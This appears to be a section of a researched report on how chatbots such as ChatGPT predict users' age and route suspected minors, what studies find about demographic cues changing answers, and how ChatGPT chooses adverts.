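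The abuser's own account is also a risk because it may contain the victim's workplace, routine and new address, copied from messages about the children, and the victim can't see or delete any of it. Studies of household assistants discuss privacy between residents, but nobody seems to have measured how often chatbot memory exposes someone to an abusive partner. A reviewer can test for this exposure by entering a plan to leave in a test account, then picking up the unlocked phone and seeing how quickly the plan appears.

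## Separating minors from adults by predicted age

A wrong guess about whether a user is an adult can move them to a different version of the chatbot or lock them out of it, while most other wrong guesses lead to an odd answer.

Companies have two ways of telling minors from adults. Age prediction uses account signals and conversations to estimate whether a user is under 18. Age verification confirms a user's age with evidence such as an identity document, though some services also accept an estimate from a selfie. ChatGPT uses prediction for most users and verification mainly for people who dispute the result.

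### What ChatGPT's age prediction looks at

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout on 20 January and named four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not publish each signal's weight. It adjusts the model as it learns which signals improve accuracy, so the weights may have changed since January.

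None of these signals is exclusive to teenagers. In ten years, the runner may spend every evening asking about algebra homework and school trips, and a teacher might raise the same topics all day. Minors can also be mistaken for adults. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a minor who uses a family computer can inherit a profile that looks adult because of what other people did on it.

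OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 straight into the teen version. It can also class an account as under 18 when the user gives an adult date of birth, if the other signals suggest the user is a minor.

A new account provides little data for predicting age. In *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) judge behavioural signals more suitable as a backup than as the main check, because these signals cannot determine a user's age on first contact. In January, OpenAI addressed this by defaulting to the safer experience whenever it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information.

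### Into the teen version and out again

The January system added protections to ordinary ChatGPT. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI expanded them into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions. OpenAI switches these on automatically for an account if the user gives a teenage age or the system estimates that the user is under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within two weeks (Constantin, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, 2026).

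The content restrictions are largely the same as in January. They reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges, material that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The August version adds break reminders and study tools, including a reminder that encourages users to work through their homework when they seem to want a finished answer. OpenAI also instructs the model not to use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and may receive an alert about a serious risk. An adult mistakenly given this version might get a homework reminder while studying for an accountancy exam.

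A prediction can change at any time. OpenAI may move someone into the teen version after they have used the adult one. They keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Users can see in the settings whether OpenAI treats their account as under 18, but they cannot edit their date of birth there. An account leaves the teen version if OpenAI later predicts that the user is an adult, if a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18, or if an adult user verifies their age.

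Persona, a separate company, handles that verification. In January OpenAI described it as a quick selfie. According to OpenAI's current help page, it can involve a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. When Persona has both, it compares the face with the photo on the document. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and does not pass them to OpenAI.

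OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate from the age check, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described the result as a yes or no. An adult who is wrongly classed as a minor and proves their age with a document may therefore give OpenAI a more exact age than it had before.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. Some adults might want to verify for that reason alone, but the option doesn't appear in the settings for accounts that OpenAI already classes as adult. Those users can object by email. For everyone else who hasn't verified, prediction can continue for as long as they use the account.

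### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI has not published how often its age prediction classes minors as adults or adults as minors. The research on guessing age from chat histories can't supply these rates, because Zaman and Garimella's volunteers were all adults.

OpenAI's system had at times classed roughly 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026. The same report estimated that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have had the adult version. The Journal was reporting on a planned mode for erotic conversations, which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in March, and the system may have improved since then.

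A 12% miss rate is also hard to interpret without the share of adults wrongly classed as minors, because a system that classed every account as a minor's would miss no minors.

The only evidence of adults being misclassified as minors comes from complaints. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had been applying the teen restrictions to a number of paying adult users since it began testing the feature, a couple of months before the wider rollout. TechRadar suggested that late-night use, a new account or questions on teenage topics might be to blame, but it was guessing from OpenAI's list of signals. The complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because adults who are classified correctly have no reason to post about it.

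The most detailed outside test checked whether age prediction missed minors. It appears in *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online. Testers used several accounts with a stated age of 19 and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to its teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and in middle school.

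The chatbot's replies reflected what they had written, and some correctly gave the user's age as 13. The software that sets the account's age category is evidently separate from the model that writes the answers, and the conversations did not change the category within the week. OpenAI lists "stated age" among its signals without explaining whether that includes a remark in a conversation or only the age given at sign-up. A parent who saw ChatGPT talking to their child as a 13-year-old could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the teen protections were on.

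The result is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure. If the system had an independent 12% chance of missing each account, it would miss three in a row only about once in 600 tries (0.12³ ≈ 0.0017). But the same team ran the accounts in a similar way, so they weren't independent, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. Testers' prompts may also differ from what real 13-year-olds type. The 12% figure probably doesn't apply to recent accounts whose users claim to be adults. Prediction also matters most for these accounts, since OpenAI doesn't need it for teenagers who give their real age.

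The test also raises the question of whether OpenAI keeps its promise to default to the safer experience when it has incomplete information. A week-old history from someone who claims to be 19 but writes about middle school seems to count as incomplete information. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the same test from inside the organisation and argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving them access.

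Identifying a user as a minor helps only if the teen version protects them. Common Sense Media chose 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had said warranted a crisis resource. It ran them on linked accounts with a stated age of 13, both before and after the August launch.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any resource, such as a hotline or a type of doctor | 77% | 74% |
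| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play in both periods. More than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, triggered no parental alerts, despite explicit conversations about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders that lasted up to an hour. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, which explains some of the missing alerts, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the launch may not account for every difference between the two periods.

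Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s because of these results. They also affect how serious it is to misclassify a minor as an adult, because a teenager in the adult version loses only the protection the teen version would have given.

### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

An age predictor typically produces a score, and the company treats an account as a minor's if the score exceeds a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold flags more minors but also more adults. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no age check could keep out every minor without also blocking many adults.

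As an illustration with invented rates, take one million accounts, 8% of which belong to minors. That makes 80,000 minors and 920,000 adults.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 72,000 (90%) | 77,600 (97%) |
| Minors missed | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Adults flagged | 46,000 (5%) | 138,000 (15%) |
| Flagged accounts that belong to minors | 61% | 36% |

The lower threshold catches 5,600 more minors but also flags 92,000 more adults, about 16 for each extra minor. At that threshold, nearly two-thirds of the people who receive a notice about their age are adults.

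Once users have stated their ages, a smaller share of the accounts the predictor flags belong to minors. Suppose half of the 80,000 minors gave their real age at sign-up and are already in the teen version. The predictor then has to find the other 40,000 among 960,000 accounts that claim to be adult. At the higher threshold it would flag 36,000 minors and the same 46,000 adults, so only 44% of the flagged accounts would belong to minors. The share would be lower still if minors who claim to be adults were harder to detect than other minors.

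When the system mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets content that the company considers unsuitable for minors. They may also see adverts, which OpenAI does not show in accounts it predicts are under 18. Parents bear some of the harm too if they believe that protections are in place. Built In adds that a company can trust its own predictor too much and assume it has reduced harm because the system produces high confidence scores.

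Adults wrongly flagged as minors have to prove their age, which is harder for some than for others. A 45-year-old can probably do it with a selfie. But age estimates from a face are unreliable near the age limit, and Rescorla and colleagues explain that such systems have to turn away people who do not look clearly older than the limit. A 19-year-old is therefore more likely to need an identity document, which some adults do not have. Adults who cover their faces for religious reasons may be unable to use either method.

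The harm from a wrong flag also depends on the service. On ChatGPT, a flagged account stays open with some limits, which 16 adults might reasonably accept to protect one child. Wrongly flagging 16 adults to protect one child is much harder to defend if the adults lose their accounts.

A reviewer could measure the missing figure, the share of adults wrongly classified as minors, without OpenAI's help. X users looked up their own gender labels for the survey by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, and ChatGPT users can look up their age category in the same way. If the true rate were 5%, a survey of 1,000 randomly selected adults would estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points 95 times out of 100. The survey would have to ask whether people had ever verified their age, because a successful appeal hides the original mistake. It should also report 18- to 24-year-olds separately, since their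 rate could be much higher than the overall one. Measuring how many minors are classified as adults is harder, because it requires parents' consent and teenagers willing to admit that they gave a false age.

### What other companies do

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so a minor it detects loses access altogether. heise online's *Youth protection* reported that Anthropic planned to judge from users' behaviour whether they were under age. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts. SQ Magazine reported that by June 2026 these users could verify their age through another company, Yoti, whose options included an age estimate from a selfie.

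Information about a user's age can also come from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. If the store identifies someone as under 18, Claude's mobile app won't let them create an account or sign in.

Appealing an age flag can be difficult for people who use screen readers. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, describes a screen-reader user's attempt to appeal after Anthropic emailed in May to say that it had found signs of a child using the account. The face scan repeatedly failed to determine an age, and Seamus had no identity document to hand. The verification link was due to expire after 28 days, and Seamus believed that months of chats and memory would then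 be lost for good. In a November update, Seamus reported passing the check with a state identity card and Yoti's app, but said that positioning a face for the camera had still not been accessible. Seamus never mentions being over 18 in May, so the original flag may have been correct, but a blind adult would have the same difficulty with the camera.

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, also stopped offering minors its main feature. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. The company introduced a model to predict users' ages at the same time. *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats* (Welle) reports that the model combines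 the types of characters a person talks to with other data from the site and from third parties. OpenAI's list of signals does not include outside data.

An account that the model classes as adult needs no further check. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that people who disputed an under-18 result could send a selfie, and that Persona would ask for an identity document only if the selfie failed. Users outside the United States were not yet seeing the checks in late November. PiunikaWeb also reported that Character.AI moved suspected minors to the restricted version immediately, so misclassified adults lost full access before they could appeal.

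Google offers versions of Gemini for younger users. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' policies, require users to be old enough to manage their own Google account or to have a parent's permission. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the version for under-13s high risk. Google also predicts users' ages on YouTube, and Biometric Update considers OpenAI's system the same kind of model.

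Meta's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 18, according to the same ConductAtlas archive. In January 2026 Meta announced that it was pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters. The pause was to include people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction classed as teenagers.

Anthropic, Character.AI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published error rates for age prediction in their chatbots. A reviewer should ask each company for the share of minors its system misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags as minors, with results for new accounts and for people close to 18. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that such systems need rigorous testing and audits and that self-regulation has proved insufficient.

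### For and against predicting age

Supporters of age prediction argue that an unchecked date of birth stops only children who answer honestly. Common Sense Media's testers entered whatever age they liked when creating accounts, and ChatGPT never required proof. Prediction gives a company another chance to identify minors after they sign up. However, the same testers spent a week trying to be identified as minors and failed. Prediction that works slowly may still help a teenager who uses ChatGPT for years, but it offers little to one who opens an account during a crisis.

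Supporters also point out that prediction spares most adults from showing a document. In the illustration, checking everyone would mean asking a million people for evidence of their age, while using the predictor at its higher threshold would mean asking 118,000. Rescorla and colleagues warn that a system that accepts only government documents will exclude many eligible people, and minors are especially unlikely to have one. They also distinguish services that block minors from services that give them safer defaults. Chatbots with a teen version are mostly the second kind, so the company has time to learn from a user's behaviour and minors have less reason to resist a check. That argument is weaker for Claude and Character.AI, which withdraw the service or its main feature from minors.

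Opponents reply that even the 882,000 people whom the predictor leaves alone lose some privacy, because the system has to analyse their accounts first. Biometric Update objects that such a system gathers ever more data, ostensibly for children's welfare but also to improve the model. An adult who discusses depression or a divorce may not expect those conversations to be used to estimate their age. OpenAI can answer that it uses general topics and habits of use, and that it already processes every message to reply. That answer would be more convincing if adults could avoid the analysis by verifying their age at any time, but the present settings do not allow this.

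Adults also object to giving up more data to correct someone else's mistake. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar understood the aim but wanted "a less invasive way", and threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie. OpenAI replies that nobody has to verify, since a flagged adult can keep using the teen version, and that Persona deletes the images within a week.

Deletion within a week reduces the risk, but users cannot check that it happens. Rescorla and colleagues write that users have to trust a company they may never have dealt with before. IT Brief Australia cites earlier breaches at other technology firms as a reason to worry about outside companies holding identity documents. Companies have not widely adopted more private methods, such as proofs that reveal only that someone is over 18.

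On balance, predicted age is easier to defend as a reason to turn on mild protections than as a reason to close an account. The case for using it would be much stronger if companies published how often the predictions are wrong.

### What the law requires

Few laws require general-purpose chatbots to establish every user's age. Most relevant laws apply to particular content, a particular kind of service, or users whom a company already knows to be minors.

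Australia's best-known rule applies to social media rather than chatbots. Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to keep Australians under 16 from creating or holding accounts, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Separate industry codes that took effect in March 2026 cover AI companions. Services that can hold sexually explicit conversations or produce material that encourages self-harm must use age checks to keep this content from minors.

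In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography, including AI tools that can generate it, to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods such as matching a face to an identity document, but rules out simply asking users for their age. At the start of 2026, a chatbot could fall outside the Act if it produced no pornography, didn't search the web and didn't let users share content with each other. Ministers said in February that they would extend the Act's rules on illegal content, which are separate from its age-check requirements, to all chatbots.

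The EU has no general requirement for chatbots to verify age. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to protect minors' privacy and safety, but does not oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. It is unclear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, but does not require age checks.

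Member states can be stricter. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* describes a deadline for users in Italy, after which the company deactivates unverified accounts. A user who misses it can recover the account through Stripe, a payments company that also checks identity. Recovery doesn't change the account's age category, so an adult in the teen version must then verify again with Persona.

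No US federal statute appears to require chatbots in general to verify age. The children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to under-13s and covers services that are aimed at children or know that a user is a child. Courts may impose further requirements on individual companies. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT, but the court had not ruled by early October 2026, according to *Age Verification Florida* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, but that order concerned Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

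A company's duties under state law often depend on what it knows about a user's age. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires break reminders and limits on sexual content for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Colorado gives online services extra duties if they know that a user is under 18 or wilfully disregard it. Predicting age may therefore give a company new legal duties. A company may also have trouble claiming ignorance if its chatbot has addressed a user as a minor. ChatGPT told one of Common Sense Media's testers, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," on an account that remained in the adult version.

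## Testing whether the guess changes what a user gets

OpenAI emails users when it moves them to the teen version of ChatGPT. But a guess about gender or family status can change an ordinary answer without notice, and the user has no second answer to compare it with. To test for this, researchers ask a chatbot the same question many times, varying only what it can learn about the user, and measure how much the answers differ.

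### How the test works

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot the same question 100 times from a user called Jack and 100 times from a user called Jill: "I've had a headache for three days. Should I see a doctor?" The researcher repeats the question because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. If the chatbot recommends a doctor to Jack 55 times and to Jill 62 times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. With 100,000 answers for each name, a gap of only half a percentage point would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers would call that gap statistically significant, which means that it probably exists, but it may still be too small to matter.

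The name in this example is a cue, meaning anything in the text that might reveal who the user is. Researchers mostly use four kinds of cue.

| Cue | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | "The user's name is Jill" | The effect of a detail that many chatbots have | The effect of gender alone, since names also hint at age, ethnicity and class |
| Stated identity | "I am a 60-year-old woman" | The effect of age or gender with little else changed | What happens when users don't mention it, as most don't |
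| Earlier conversation | A real chat written by a woman, then the question | The effect of something close to ordinary use | Which part mattered, since topic, length and style change too |
| Dialect | The question reworded in African American English | The effect of how someone writes | The effect of race alone, since the question itself has changed |

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model guessed anything about the user, because a particular word or the length of the text may have caused the change. To check for a guess, researchers can ask the model to describe the user or, if they have access to its internal activations, change the ones that represent the user and see whether the answer changes.

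### OpenAI's 2024 study of names

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a test in which the company gave six of its models the same real user requests under names associated with men or women and with four racial or ethnic groups. The test covered 66 kinds of task, and GPT-4o compared the replies so that researchers did not have to read private chats.

Replies were equally good whatever the user's name, with similar rates of accuracy and invented facts. In around 0.1% of cases, GPT-4o classified the difference between replies as reflecting a harmful stereotype. The rate reached about 1% in some subject areas on older models, and was highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Longer, open-ended tasks, especially "Write a story", were the most likely to produce these stereotyped differences. Some differences were a matter of taste. For example, users with female-sounding names more often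 got stories about female characters, which some of them might have liked.

If a chatbot answered 100 million requests a day from users whose names it knew, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 replies a day. That rate is approximate, because GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters a little over 90% of the time on gender stereotypes and less often on racial ones. The ratings are better evidence that stereotyped replies are rare than of any exact rate.

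The models in that study are now old, but OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, so the method's limits still matter. The study covered mainly English conversations and only two genders. It also relied on names, which later turned out to be one of the weakest cues.

### Advice that follows someone else's conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations from the PRISM collection as the cue, adding a new question to the end of each as if the same person had asked it. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The researchers wrote them so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones.

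The researchers measured sensitivity and bias in Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Sensitivity was the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between two groups. Bias was a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions on a subject.

Sensitivity was high. In some subjects, the models' answers differed on more than half of the questions when the researchers compared women with men or Black users with white users. Age had effects on a similar scale. Several of the biases were unfavourable to older people, women or non-binary people:

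- For the same symptoms, the models recommended a doctor less often to older users. They also suggested lower starting salaries to them and gave them more politically conservative answers.
- Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.
- Qwen recommended a doctor less often to non-binary users than to men.

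One bias favoured women, to whom Llama recommended higher salaries than to men.

The "more than half of the questions" figure measures how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability that a model would answer "Yes", so a shift from 62% to 60% could count as a difference. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. The size of the differences is easiest to judge for salary, where the largest average gap was just over $400.

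The study also does not show how the models came to treat people differently. Some users may have stated their age or gender in the earlier conversation, in which case the model would not have had to infer it.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Two studies from 2026 reused many of these questions to see whether a reviewer would reach the same conclusion with a different cue, and often the conclusion changed.

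In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with ten invented users, each defined by a single age, gender or ethnicity. They used six cues to convey that attribute to the models and collected 10.5 million responses. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons across eight tasks and three attributes.

Only 1 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups when a name appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. The number was 9 with earlier conversations by real people, and 20 when users stated their identity in their own message. The models may have treated such a statement as a request for a tailored answer, even when it was irrelevant to the question.

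The effect of age can depend heavily on the cue. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people than to younger ones, and they more often advised older people to seek medical attention, by more than ten percentage points. Both gaps appeared only when users stated their age. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for older people's conversations, using the same questions but different models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may assume older people have more work experience or poorer health. The salary questions already gave the applicant's experience, so a model that assumed more because of age would count experience twice.

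Responses to non-binary users differed significantly from those to men, women or both on six of the eight tasks, mostly when users stated their gender. A test based on names would have missed this, because no name reliably identifies someone as non-binary. When the researchers used unisex names as a substitute, they found no significant differences.

The result for real conversations is less certain than the others. Each invented user had only five conversations, and the researchers did not control the topics. A difference between men and women could therefore have come from what ten people happened to discuss.

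Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, looked more closely at whether cues agree. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signaled gender through names, stated identities and earlier conversations, and used the same cues plus dialect for race.

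In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least one cue produced a clear gap favouring women and at least one other produced a clear gap favouring men. Cues also produced clear race gaps in opposite directions in eight combinations. A reviewer who relied on one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 22.6% of the time for gender and 32.4% for race. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

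Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race, which helps separate the effect of a guess from other reactions to the text. When Black users stated their race, GPT-5.2 and Llama identified it 99% of the time. Given an earlier conversation instead, all three models did so less than 2% of the time. The third model, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did. The wording apparently changed its answers without any guess about race, or at least without one that OLMo 2 reported. Reading level, a measure of sentence length and word difficulty, significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

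Tonneau and colleagues presented stated identity as a memory entry, with wording such as "User is a Black male". A chatbot with memory can receive something very similar at the start of every conversation, so this cue is more realistic than it may seem, even though few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as "a 60-year-old woman". If the chatbot saves a guess as a note, a weak hint in one chat becomes the sort of explicit statement that changed answers most in the tests. None of these studies tracked whether a guess from a conversation was saved to memory and then changed a later answer, so nobody knows how often this happens.

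### How large the differences are

Statistical significance is a poor measure of what a user gains or loses. To measure that, Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of Kearney's experiment, using PRISM and the second collection of conversations from their probe tests. They added 50 questions on each subject to every conversation and recorded the actual answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

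Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On a salary of $80,000, those amounts are about 0.4% and 1.1%. These figures cover every attribute in the data, including ethnicity and region; for gender in PRISM, the differences were closer to $100. On the other subjects, even the largest gap was about two answers in 50.

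On age, Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older people, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger people. Both studies used PRISM, so the difference probably comes from the models or how the researchers measured the answers.

Individual conversations had a much larger effect. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 depending on which conversation came first, and answers on the other subjects by up to 50 percentage points. Comparing $342 with $20,000 exaggerates the contrast, because the first is a difference between group averages and the second is a difference between extremes. A fairer comparison takes pairs of users and asks how far apart their recommendations typically are. These are Gemma's results for PRISM:

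| Average salary difference between two users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group added only $4 to $25. Most of the difference remained even when two people from the same group discussed the same topic, but PRISM's 22 topics are broad. In the second collection, which has 560 narrower topics, a statistical model using topics, demographics and writing features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about tight budgets or job hunting led to lower ones.

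### Whether small gaps are reassuring

These results are good evidence against the fear that a chatbot works out a user's gender from a short chat and then gives women much worse advice. Kimi could barely infer gender from a single PRISM conversation, and the average gaps between groups were small. But the results don't settle the matter, for several reasons.

The models had to reply with "Yes", "No" or a single number, which could hide some differences. A normal reply to the headache question might recommend a doctor to both Jack and Jill but treat Jill's pain as stress, and a one-word answer wouldn't show that. The format could also exaggerate differences, because a model almost evenly divided between two answers has to pick one when it would otherwise have explained both. The available evidence on longer answers is mixed. OpenAI found more stereotypes in longer replies, but the only open-ended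 task Weeber and colleagues used was among those with the fewest differences.

Answers can also differ between groups because the groups discuss different topics, even when the model makes no guess about the user. Younger people in PRISM were more likely to discuss job hunting, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger people overall. Women in the same data talked more about pets, which made the models more likely to recommend a doctor, and more about managing relationships, which made the models less likely to recommend one. These two effects could cancel out in the average for women, but a woman who had asked about her marriage would still be less likely to be told to have a symptom checked.

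Topic explains only part of the link between demographic groups and answers. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical models, the influence of demographic features typically fell by about 15%. The rest might reflect unmeasured differences in wording, or some inference about the user. They also instructed Llama and Qwen to avoid bias based on user characteristics, but the average salary gap between the most distinct groups stayed almost the same, at $336 compared with $334. One would expect this if the models were reacting mainly to the conversation and not to a guess about who the user was.

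The tests also used short histories. PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, and the added question was unrelated to the earlier conversation. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that a model can infer much more about age from months of chats, so gaps could be larger for a long-term user.

Variation between conversations may matter more to an individual user than any gap between groups. Someone who asks about cheap flights and then about a job offer could receive a lower salary figure than someone with the same job and experience who first asked about five-star hotels. That would be bad advice, though not discrimination in the usual sense.

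### When a different answer is harmful

Some differences are errors, some are unfair and some are what the user wanted, and measuring only the size of a gap doesn't show which kind it is.

A wrong guess can harm the user. For example, a 52-year-old accountant with 25 years' experience asks a chatbot about homework for an evening programming course, then later asks how to negotiate a salary. The chatbot guesses from the homework questions that the user is a recent graduate and suggests an entry-level figure. With the accountant's actual age and experience, it would probably give better advice.

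A correct guess about a user's gender can still harm them when gender should not affect the answer. Suppose a woman asks about a benefit that is open to men and women on the same terms. If the chatbot correctly infers that she is a woman, and this makes it more likely to tell her wrongly that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. A system that identified women more accurately would give more of them this wrong answer.

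In other cases, users would want the chatbot to take their age, gender or family status into account. A 67-year-old American who asks about health insurance before leaving a job needs to hear about Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. An answer written for a 30-year-old would be of little use to them.

Deciding which differences are acceptable takes knowledge of the subject. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that their medical questions had the same answer for everyone, but Weeber and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail in some cases. Extreme tiredness and nausea are signs of a heart attack for many women but may not be an emergency for most men. A chatbot that gave both the same reassurance would pass a test of equal treatment, but a woman who relied on it could die.

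A reviewer therefore needs two sets of questions, one in which the user's age or gender should change the answer and one in which it should not. A system that ignores everything about its users would do well on the second set and badly on the first. The reviewer should also include a version of the questions with no information about the user, because a comparison between groups will not reveal a loss of accuracy that is the same for every group. In one task, Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge who was at fault in disputes described on Reddit, and adding any personal cue lowered accuracy, by up to seven points.

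### How ChatGPT chooses adverts

A guess can also affect which adverts a user sees with an answer. OpenAI started testing adverts in the United States in February 2026 and launched them in the UK and four other countries in August. They appear below ChatGPT's responses on the Free and Go plans, but not in temporary chats.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. The choice of advert depends on the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the advert itself. If ad personalisation is on, it can also depend on memory, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. Personalised adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

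With personalisation on, the advertising system can also use ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current chat, so a guess in one of those replies could affect which adverts the user sees. If ChatGPT wrote "as a new mum, you may want to start slowly" to the runner, the system could use that sentence even though the runner had never mentioned being a mother.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, says an auction selects among eligible adverts, taking into account relevance as well as price. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or ask the system to favour outcomes such as purchases.

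OpenAI does not place adverts near conversations on sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, so a question about bleeding in early pregnancy should have no advert beneath it. But an advert might appear beneath a question about prams, which could reveal the same pregnancy.

OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, but a minor who claims to be an adult may see them if age prediction fails to flag the account as a minor's, as it did in Common Sense Media's test. People who use ChatGPT without logging in have no account to classify, and OpenAI limits their adverts to those it considers suitable for all ages.

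### Whether advertisers can target age, gender or family status

OpenAI does not appear to let advertisers select people by age, gender or family status. Jon Loomer, who writes about online advertising, notes in *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers could at first only choose a location and write "context hints". OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* defines these hints as descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords a product may be relevant to. They guide ad matching but are not strict rules.

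A hint can still approximate a demographic group. A shop that can't select "mothers aged 25 to 34" could instead describe conversations about returning to work after maternity leave. Most people who saw the advert would probably be women with young children, though a manager drafting a leave policy might see it too.

Advertisers can also upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers, then show adverts only to those people or exclude them, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. The people on a maternity shop's customer list are probably pregnant or buying for someone who is, but this family information comes from the shop rather than ChatGPT. OpenAI also lets advertisers adjust their bids for people on a list while continuing to reach others. Lapis' *How Does ChatGPT Ads Targeting Work in 2026?* (2026), a guide from an advertising company, gives the range as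 one tenth to ten times the normal bid.

OpenAI's own matching is harder to check. A system that learns which users buy prams will tend to show pram adverts to parents, even if it has no category called "parent". OpenAI doesn't specify which "select signals" from past chats and memory it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether they include an inferred age or gender. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised safeguards against narrow targeting but did not define what counts as too narrow.

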